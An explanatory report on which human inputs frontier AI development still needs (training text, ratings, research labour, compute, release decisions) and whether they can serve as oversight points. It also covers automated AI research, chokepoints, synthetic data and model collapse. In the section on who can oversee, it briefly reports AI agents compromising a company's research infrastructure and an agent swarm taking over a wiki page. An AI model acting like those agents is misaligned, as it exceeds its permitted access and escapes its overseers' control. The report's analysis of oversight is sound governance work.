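# The human inputs that frontier AI development still needs, and whether they can serve as oversight points

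## How a frontier model is made and where people come in

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can write text, produce code, analyse images or carry out long tasks on a computer. Building one takes data, specialised labour and compute, meaning the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

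People supply much of what goes into a frontier model. They write the text it learns from, rate its answers, set it problems, write and check code, choose which ideas to try, and decide when to train and release. AI systems have begun to take over some of this work, much faster in some areas than in others. This affects safety as well as speed, because a person who does part of the work may notice that something is wrong. An oversight point is a place in development where someone can see what is happening and has the power to change or stop it. Finding these points requires knowing how developers make a model.

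### From plan to release

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, gives enough detail to follow most of the model's development. The model is not at the very front of the field, since its makers compare it with Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic. But they built it without distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one's outputs, so they had to go through every stage themselves.

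Ruling out distillation was itself a choice of research direction, and a costly one. The team accepted that imitation is the faster way to gain capabilities, and held that it leaves a model less steerable and less robust. Smaller choices about design followed. Ideas that help a small model often help less as compute grows, so the team tested them on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, the smallest with 365 million active parameters and the largest with about 36 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts; the active ones are those the model uses for any given piece of text.) For the existing design, the team fitted a curve

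$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on training, $L$ is the model's error on text it has not seen, $E$ is the error that remains however much compute one spends, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that fit the results. Suppose a new design reaches error $L'$ with compute $C'$. Solving the curve for compute gives the amount that the existing design would need to do as well, and dividing by $C'$ gives the new design's efficiency gain:

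$$\text{efficiency gain} = \frac{1}{C'}\left(\frac{A}{L'-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A value above 1 favours the new design. One alternative layout was slightly better when the team counted calculations (1.03) but clearly worse when it counted training time (0.82). The team kept its existing layout. A computer can produce both figures, but people had to judge which one should decide the matter, because that depends on what the company most wants to save.

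Microsoft AI then gathered 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) of human-generated text and code from public and licensed sources, including web pages, books, academic papers, news and public code on GitHub. It used no text from language models in pre-training and tried to remove AI-generated material from what it had collected. By volume, the largest human contribution came from people who had no part in the project and mostly wrote for other purposes. Cleaning, filtering and de-duplicating such a collection can also take a lot of labour, though machines help. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* lists synthetic data (data that a model produces) among the means of describing the collected material and classifying it by quality.

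In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict this material piece by piece. Microsoft AI used about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and, after the main run, trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens weighted towards science, mathematics and code. Other developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Much of the human work during a run is monitoring, in which engineers look for faults and recover the run when something breaks.

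A pre-trained model can continue a text but has no settled way of behaving. Post-training gives it one, largely through reinforcement learning. The model tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. In mathematics or programming, software can often check the answer and give the reward automatically. For tone or helpfulness, the reward usually starts with people judging which of two answers is better. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and the use of tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined their abilities in a single model. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* argues for keeping people involved because their preferences show directly whether a better benchmark score means a better experience for users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls post-training "highly labour-intensive"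 but adds that synthetic data is making it less so. Microsoft AI used synthetic data in post-training MAI-Thinking-1, though it had kept such data out of the pre-training text.

Testing runs alongside all of this. Microsoft AI scored the model on public benchmarks (it solved 52.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems), had people compare its answers side by side with those of other models, and wrote its own safety tests. Red-teamers, both inside the company and independent of it, tried to make the model misbehave. Before anyone runs a test, someone also has to write the policy on which requests the model should refuse, and refusing more requests may make it safer but makes it less useful.

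To release a model, developers combine it with other components, such as filters that block harmful content, and decide who may use it and how. They can offer it through an online service that they control, or publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The paper reports that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. A check just before release may therefore come too late to catch what a model does inside the company.

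Every stage depends on chips, buildings and electricity. OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Operations Engineer* describes a team that keeps computing equipment reliable and works closely with colleagues in manufacturing, networks and capacity planning. Toner and colleagues add the work of raising money, hiring staff, and buying or renting the hardware. This work is slow, physical and expensive, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names chip fabrication and electricity grid expansion among the things that could hold back AI progress even if the models kept improving.

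### The work as a list of tasks

Stages are an awkward unit for measuring how much of the work AI has taken over, because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, occur in several stages. Economists who study automation usually start instead from O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 jobs in the United States. But its closest entry to an AI researcher is far too vague to help. The first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

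The research group Epoch AI drew up a finer list in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the research work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which applies the list to the work of the company's own AI agents, explains the categories roughly as follows:

- **Decide:** which projects to start or continue, and where to put resources.
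- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and test runs, hardware, and the service that users reach.
- **Analyse:** experiments, models, deployments and work done elsewhere.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, progress and decisions.

Each category has subcategories. For example, "Run" covers monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the public service stable. The authors tried to list two parts of a task separately if AI might plausibly take them over at very different times. They then rated every task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

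| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of value | All of the work |
| 1 | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3 | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
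| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Tracing the cause of a crash shows how the scale works. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a little text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude found the one debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two to three days. This was a 4 by the scale's wording, since Claude did most of the job from a general request with an engineer in charge. However, Anthropic chose to publish this success, and a fair rating for crash tracing in general would have to count the failures too.

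The authors call their ratings "quite subjective" and invite corrections. They also warn in a note that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble today's human research, in which case a list based on today's workflow would miss what mattered. Even in today's workflow, a task can become unnecessary without any AI learning to do it. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo on a project's main findings, which AI systems may not need if they can share results in some other way. Managers and inspectors would then lose a record they can read.

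### When AI does the research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do part of the work of developing new ones. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up this work, including coding assistants. The *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, applies the term to the growing delegation of research work to AI. If the process no longer needed human intervention, it would become what many call recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously.

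Taken literally, those definitions would exclude a company in which one person signs off on work that nobody has time to read. It makes more sense to define recursive self-improvement as AI systems developing their own successors with little *or* no human involvement.

The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that machines smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". No company reports having reached that point. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had not, and that the outcome was not inevitable. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. AISI said the same about priorities and judgement two months later, but its wording is so close to OpenAI's that the two statements may not be independent evidence.

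Even partial automation of AI research could weaken oversight. People could in principle follow every contribution an AI system makes, but Toner and colleagues doubt they would, because automated research would probably produce fewer results that people can readily understand and leave them less time to review each one. Faster progress would also give people outside the laboratory less time to respond.

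### Who is in a position to oversee

A company overseeing itself can see the most. Its staff can read the code and the logs, and they can halt the work. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training relied on after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The weakness of self-oversight is the company's motives. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects.

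Outside auditors see only what the company lets them see, which is often the finished or nearly finished model. An independent red team can learn a good deal about how a model responds to attack, but its tests will not show who chose the research direction or how much of the training code people read.

Unlike auditors, governments can require disclosure by law and restrict the sale of chips. But they usually see little of companies' daily work, and much of what they see depends on cooperation. AISI has tested some models before release since 2024 and has more recently attacked frontier companies' internal monitoring systems to look for weaknesses, but it describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Legal powers also have geographic limits, and Toner and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and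 outside the EU.

An oversight point that one of these parties can use may therefore be invisible to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test most advanced models, and least about the systems that companies use only internally. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed the incident. An auditor or ministry that relied on OpenAI's disclosures would not have known there was an incident to act on.

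### Needed, and useful for oversight

Seven kinds of human input run through the process:

- text that people wrote, for pre-training;
- ratings, demonstrations and expert-made tasks, for post-training;
- code, experiments and the review of what comes out of them;
- the choice of research directions and the judgement of results;
- the design of tests;
- chips and data centres, with the labour of making and running them;
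- decisions to train, pause and release, and the staff who carry them out.

A human input can be essential to development without giving anyone a chance to oversee it. Microsoft AI could not have built MAI-Thinking-1 as it did without 30 trillion tokens of other people's writing and code, but producing that material gave no one a way to see or stop the training run. Approving a release takes a few people a short time and adds nothing to the model's capabilities, but a person with the power to refuse can keep the model from the public.

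## How to test whether an input is needed and whether it can be controlled

We can test whether AI development needs an input by working out what would happen to progress if the input disappeared or stopped growing. A person or body can control an input if they can see it in use, can withhold it, and have the right to do so. An input can pass either test and fail the other.

### What happens to progress without it

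Removing an input tests whether it is needed, while holding it fixed as other inputs grow tests whether it is a bottleneck, meaning that its scarcity limits the pace of the whole process. A company that lost everyone entitled to approve its budget would soon come to a halt, but doubling the number of those people would not speed it up, so they are needed without being a bottleneck. For human labour, holding the input fixed is usually more informative, because a company can multiply its AI agents much faster than it can hire people.

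The simplest way to calculate the result is Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument behind it in 1967, about computers with many processors. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose half the work becomes 8 times faster. That half now takes 1/16 of the original total time and the other half still takes 8/16, so the whole is 16/9, or about 1.78, times faster. The unchanged half now takes up 89% of the total time, up from 50%. If people do that half, they have become much more of a bottleneck even though their own work hasn't changed. Even if the faster half took no time, the whole would be only 2 times faster. That maximum speedup rises to 10 once AI can speed up 90% of the work.

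Amdahl's law assumes that the different kinds of work always go together in fixed proportions. Researchers have more freedom than that. When code is cheap, they can test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which version deserves a test. Economists describe this freedom with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, a number for how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. It appears in the constant-elasticity production function:

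$$Y=\left[a X_1^{\rho}+(1-a)X_2^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the amounts of the two inputs, and $a$ is the weight of the first. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $X_1^{a}X_2^{1-a}$, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. The inputs are complements, like left and right shoes, when $\sigma$ is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. The table shows output when the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and only one changes.

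| Elasticity | Input up tenfold | Input growing without end | Input cut to a tenth | Input removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | approaches 2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no ceiling | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | no ceiling | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The middle columns matter for forecasting. If AI supplies ten times as much of one kind of work while people supply the same amount of the other, the gain could be modest or large depending on the elasticity. The last two columns matter for oversight because they show the effect of withholding an input. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting one input to a tenth of its level would reduce output by 82%. At an elasticity of 2, the same cut would reduce output by 57%, and withholding the input entirely would still leave a quarter of the output.

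### What is known about the real number

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity between research labour and the compute that companies use for research. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which gave them 27 observations (one company in one year each) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, then compute can stand in for people. The regression is

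$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $L$ is labour, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. The slope came out at 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes.

In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. They do this because leading models keep growing, so an experiment at close to full size needs more compute each year. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

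The first version is closer to the truth if small experiments reliably predict what will help a large model, and the second is closer if ideas have to be tested at close to full size. Microsoft AI's ladder of test models suggests that both are partly right, since the team learned from small models but also needed larger ones.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, although the paper describes its checks as giving qualitatively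 similar results.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which is far from a third of training compute. A wrong ratio would not distort the regressions if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The best remedy would be for AI companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A much cheaper one is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

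Cunningham and colleagues also approach the need test from another direction. They work out how strongly better AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to accelerate with no growth in human labour or compute. Their condition multiplies three responses:

$$\begin{aligned}&(\text{progress from more research})\\&\times(\text{research from better AI})\\&\times(\text{better AI from more efficient algorithms})>1\end{aligned}$$

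They put the first factor at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. To estimate the actual increase, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves over the 16 points by which the company's models had improved. That gives about 9% per point, and they think the fourfold estimate is too high. On these numbers, progress would slow if people and compute stopped growing, so development still needs both.

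This calculation is rough, and the gap between 9% and 15% may be closing, because the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers. In a research note for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, Whitfill and Cunningham call the middle factor the most uncertain. They list several possible bottlenecks, including data and compute for experiments, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

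Other work assumes an elasticity rather than measuring it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1, but lets AI progress shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. This is a reasonable way to model Amdahl's ceiling, which rises as the human share falls. However, the model leaves out the possibility that compute for experiments becomes the limit.

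### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found a way to learn something about both the elasticity and the gain from AI without a company's internal data. In a July 2026 note, Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor now merges 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total effective output has risen. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, AI has sped up nothing else, and a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, then a Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83.

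Amdahl's law gave only 1.78 for what look like the same numbers, because it starts from coding being 8 times faster, whereas Kwa starts from people producing 8 times as much code. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding would free people to do the other work, and they would never want more than twice the old amount of code. Since they produced 8 times as much, either the proportions are not fixed or much of the code has little value.

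The general version uses two equations, where $g$ is the speed-up in coding, $\beta$ is the share of time that coding used to take, $U$ is the uplift and $M$ is the increase in code:

$$U=\left[\beta g^{\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}},\qquad M=\frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

With $M=8$ and $\beta=0.5$, the uplift hardly depends on the elasticity between coding and other research work. If the elasticity is 0.5, researchers would now spend only 17% of their time on coding, so coding must have become 23 times faster to produce that much code, and the uplift is 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, they would spend 83% of their time on coding, so it need only be 4.8 times faster, and the uplift is 2.91. Kwa finds a speed-up above 23 times implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

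The main objection is that lines of code vary in value. In a METR trial from early 2025, software developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 if we take the middle of that range and allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. People also write code they would never have bothered with when coding took more effort. If AI-written code were 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of it were close to worthless, the real increase would be 2.7-fold and the simple estimate would be 1.6. People also don't always know which uses of their time are productive. Developers in the same trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

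Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, so wordier code cannot explain much of the steep rise since then. He estimates an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. The objection seems strong enough to make any particular figure unreliable, but not to show that the uplift is negligible.

Making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because testing their ideas still takes compute. In one formula that Kwa borrows, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, multiplying labour by 2.83 speeds up progress by only 1.77 times, and doubling the pace would take a labour uplift of 3.5 times.

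The same formula is used in a debate about what is driving Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck in the year ahead. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the 80% is too high. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and Tadepalli finds that counting this compute separately brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli takes this as a reason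 to regulate research compute. If the argument is right, limiting that compute would also limit how much companies gain from automating their researchers.

### Dividing the work and putting it back together

Even with enough AI researchers and enough compute, a company might be unable to use them all at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models have missed this constraint. The models allow for some wasted effort when more researchers work at the same time, but they still assume that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find the improvements, install them and test them, and then probably repeat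 the process.

Trammell therefore treats useful research effort as limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the ability to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. AI research has two constraints of the second kind. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but don't necessarily shorten any of them. A million AI researchers are also useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results.

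The outcome depends on how fast this ability improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it lags behind that number but still improves faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves more slowly than the technology, automation might raise the growth rate only once. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time, and finding the point at which extra agents stop helping.

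People do much of the dividing and combining of work today, so this could remain a necessary human input. But Trammell also expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. If the remaining limit is the time experiments take, it will slow development without giving anyone the power to stop it.

### Who can see it and withhold it

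A chokepoint is an input that a few identifiable parties can withhold and that others cannot quickly replace. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make an input practical to govern. The first four questions below cover these properties, and the other two make explicit how long a control would last and who may use it.

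- Can outsiders detect that someone has the input or is using it?
- Can its holder exclude others from using it?
- Can anyone measure how much of it a developer has?
- Do only a few suppliers provide it?
- Would a developer need a long time to replace it or do without it?
- Does the person or body able to withhold it have legitimate authority to do so?

Sastry and colleagues rated the main inputs to AI on their four properties.

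| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Measurable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These are judgements, but there are clear reasons for them. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, only one user at a time can have a chip's full power, and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. But even a company's own managers would struggle to say how much talent they have, and measures such as citation counts favour older researchers and some fields over others.

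An input can rate high for detectability even if outsiders cannot see what it is being used to build. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training a model, or what kind. To provide that information, the operator would have to monitor its customers' work and report on it, which raises privacy problems. An inspector needs that information to use the input for oversight, and not just to cut off supplies.

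Replacement time matters because a developer may be able to substitute something quite different for a missing input. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 10,000 chips today, then even at the slowest of these rates a developer could train an equally capable one five years later on about 40 of the same chips, few enough to escape notice. A control on chips can therefore continue to restrict the training of the most capable models, if these still need large clusters, after it has stopped restricting the training of models as capable as last year's.

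The last question is about authority because the ability to stop something is not the same as oversight. A saboteur can stop a training run by cutting the power to a data centre, for example. Some powers would be wrong to use even where they exist. Sastry and colleagues say civil liberties rightly limit how far governments may control what researchers work on and with whom. People can also have legitimate power over a project without being able to examine the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such residents can affect how much compute a company gets, but they don't learn what it would have trained there.

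Developers need the text they have already stored, but it is almost impossible to withhold from them. Text is easy to copy, and taking a page off the web does not remove it from anyone's disk. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem" and compare it to the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. An author can refuse to supply new work, and a court might order a company to delete what it holds, but the order would work only if someone could find all the copies.

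Conversely, if the law required a named official to sign off on each release, the signature would score zero on the test of need, yet a law-abiding company could not release a model without it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that regulation could keep people employed in AI research even after AI could do the work.

How much control such a signature gives depends on the law behind it. METR's *Notes* list four sets of rules that cover frontier developers, which are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. A rule that requires a company to publish a safety plan or report an incident lets outsiders see more, but it doesn't let them refuse.

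## Human-written text for pre-training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The text itself contains the correct answer, so nobody has to label it. People had already put trillions of tokens of writing on the web for other reasons. As developers gained compute, they also wanted more text, because making a model larger brings diminishing returns if the amount of text stays the same.

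### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later updated with figures for 2024, tried to work out when developers would exhaust the supply. They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token:

$$\frac{250\ \text{billion}\times 7{,}000}{4}\approx 440\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

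All three figures are uncertain, so the researchers estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10–40% of web text was good enough to use, but that training on the same text several times could be as useful as having three to five times as much fresh text. These two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving about 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, developers would use up the stock in about 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

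At that rate the largest datasets would have reached nearly 60 trillion tokens by 2026. The published figures are lower. Microsoft AI collected 30 trillion tokens for MAI-Thinking-1. Willison (2026) reports 45 trillion for Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, but that figure includes images, audio and video. The leading companies rarely publish exact figures, so their datasets may have kept to the trend.

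### Text that models write

Models now produce a growing share of training text, mostly by rephrasing human text. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about California's electricity in 2019. The rephrased version changes the wording but keeps the year, the figure of 285 terawatt-hours and solar power's one-fifth share. Tramel also reports that Nemotron-CC, a web dataset that Nvidia researchers built in 2024, was already 30% synthetic.

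Two reports from 2026 describe heavier use of synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a training mix with over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. DatologyAI, the company that made the data, gives a higher figure of more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens in *Eating the Rainbow*. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of models whose training text was nearly half synthetic.

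| Training data | Year | Total tokens | Synthetic tokens | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | 6.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 30% |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 20 trillion | over 8 trillion | over 40% |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 22 trillion | about 10 trillion | about 45% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion | none added | 0% |

Rephrasing also makes poor text usable. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had a small model rewrite web pages with the lowest quality ratings as tutorials, then mixed the result with an equal amount of high-quality web text. A model trained on this mixture averaged 12.99 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 11.82 for high-quality text alone and 8.83 for the original poor pages. Nvidia used a similar method for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and produced 2.1 trillion new tokens from second-tier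 web pages. The usable share of the web may therefore be larger than Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

Mixtures of human-written and synthetic text generally work better than synthetic text alone, but researchers disagree about the best proportions. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rephrased text were no faster than those trained only on web text. Kang and colleagues put the best synthetic share at about 30%, whereas Niklaus and colleagues got their best results at 60–80%.

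Part of this disagreement probably comes from how the studies measured success. Kang and colleagues measured how well their models predicted human text. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, and they warn that text rewritten as questions and answers looks more like a benchmark. Their models trained on rewritten text did worse than the web-text baseline on two tests of everyday common sense. The 5-to-10-fold speed-up may also overstate the benefit of rephrasing, since the web text in that comparison was unfiltered.

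Larger models seem to benefit more from human text. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well. The *K2-Horizon* team compared three mixtures and found that the best one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model would probably be the worst at 32 billion, although the predicted gap was only about two points. The team chose a mixture with more web text. If this pattern holds for frontier models, small experiments overstate how much human text a developer can replace.

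Human and synthetic text are close substitutes over a wide range, but none of these experiments removed the human input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared 10 billion tokens of original web text with rewritten versions of the same documents and a mixture of both. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, respectively. The content of the documents apparently mattered much more than who worded them, and that content came from people.

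### Model collapse

If models can rewrite human text, they could also learn from the rewritten text, rewrite it again, and so on. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed how this can cause "model collapse", in which successive models first lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually most of its variety.

The same thing happens without any language model. Start with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a variance of 1. Then:

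1. Draw 100 samples from it.
2. Fit a new normal distribution to them, using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean.
3. Draw 100 samples from the new distribution, and repeat.

Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. With 100 samples, the fitted variance is on average 99% of the previous variance. After $k$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the expected variance is

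$$E[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k\sigma_0^2,\qquad 0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

So about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, and less than 1% after 500.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 in step 2 corrects the bias. The average variance over many runs then stays at 1, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any single run still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel out (a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%).

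Rare things disappear first. Something that appears on average once in 200 samples has a 61% chance of being absent from a set of 100. If it is absent, the next model assigns it zero probability, and no later model can recover it. A bell curve is an exception because it never assigns any value a probability of exactly zero, but extreme values still become ever less likely. Language models add further errors because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best fit.

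To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small model that Meta had already pre-trained, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text. When they kept a random 10% of it, performance fell only slightly.

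Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained sequences of small language models on short stories. Error rose when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so this experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not humans wrote it.

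They also proved the point for a simple linear model. If the first model's error is 1, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{replacing:}\quad &1+1+1+\dots+1=n\\ \text{adding:}\quad &\text{at most }1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}<\tfrac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64\end{aligned}$$

By round $i$, the newest data make up only $1/i$ of the collection, so their mistakes carry a weight of $1/i$, or $1/i^2$ in the squared error. Producing more and more synthetic data without keeping the original only slows the growth in error. Even when the team added new data to the old, error still rose slowly in models that generate pictures of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared.

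*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that harm persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero, which seems to contradict this reply. But it holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a human one. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that people use "model collapse" to mean several different things, and they seem to be doing so here. Error can stay bounded and still be higher than it would have been with only human data, but a developer that has already used all the good human text doesn't have that option. The finding in *Strong Model Collapse* matters more for future web crawls, where machine text may displace human writing without anyone noticing.

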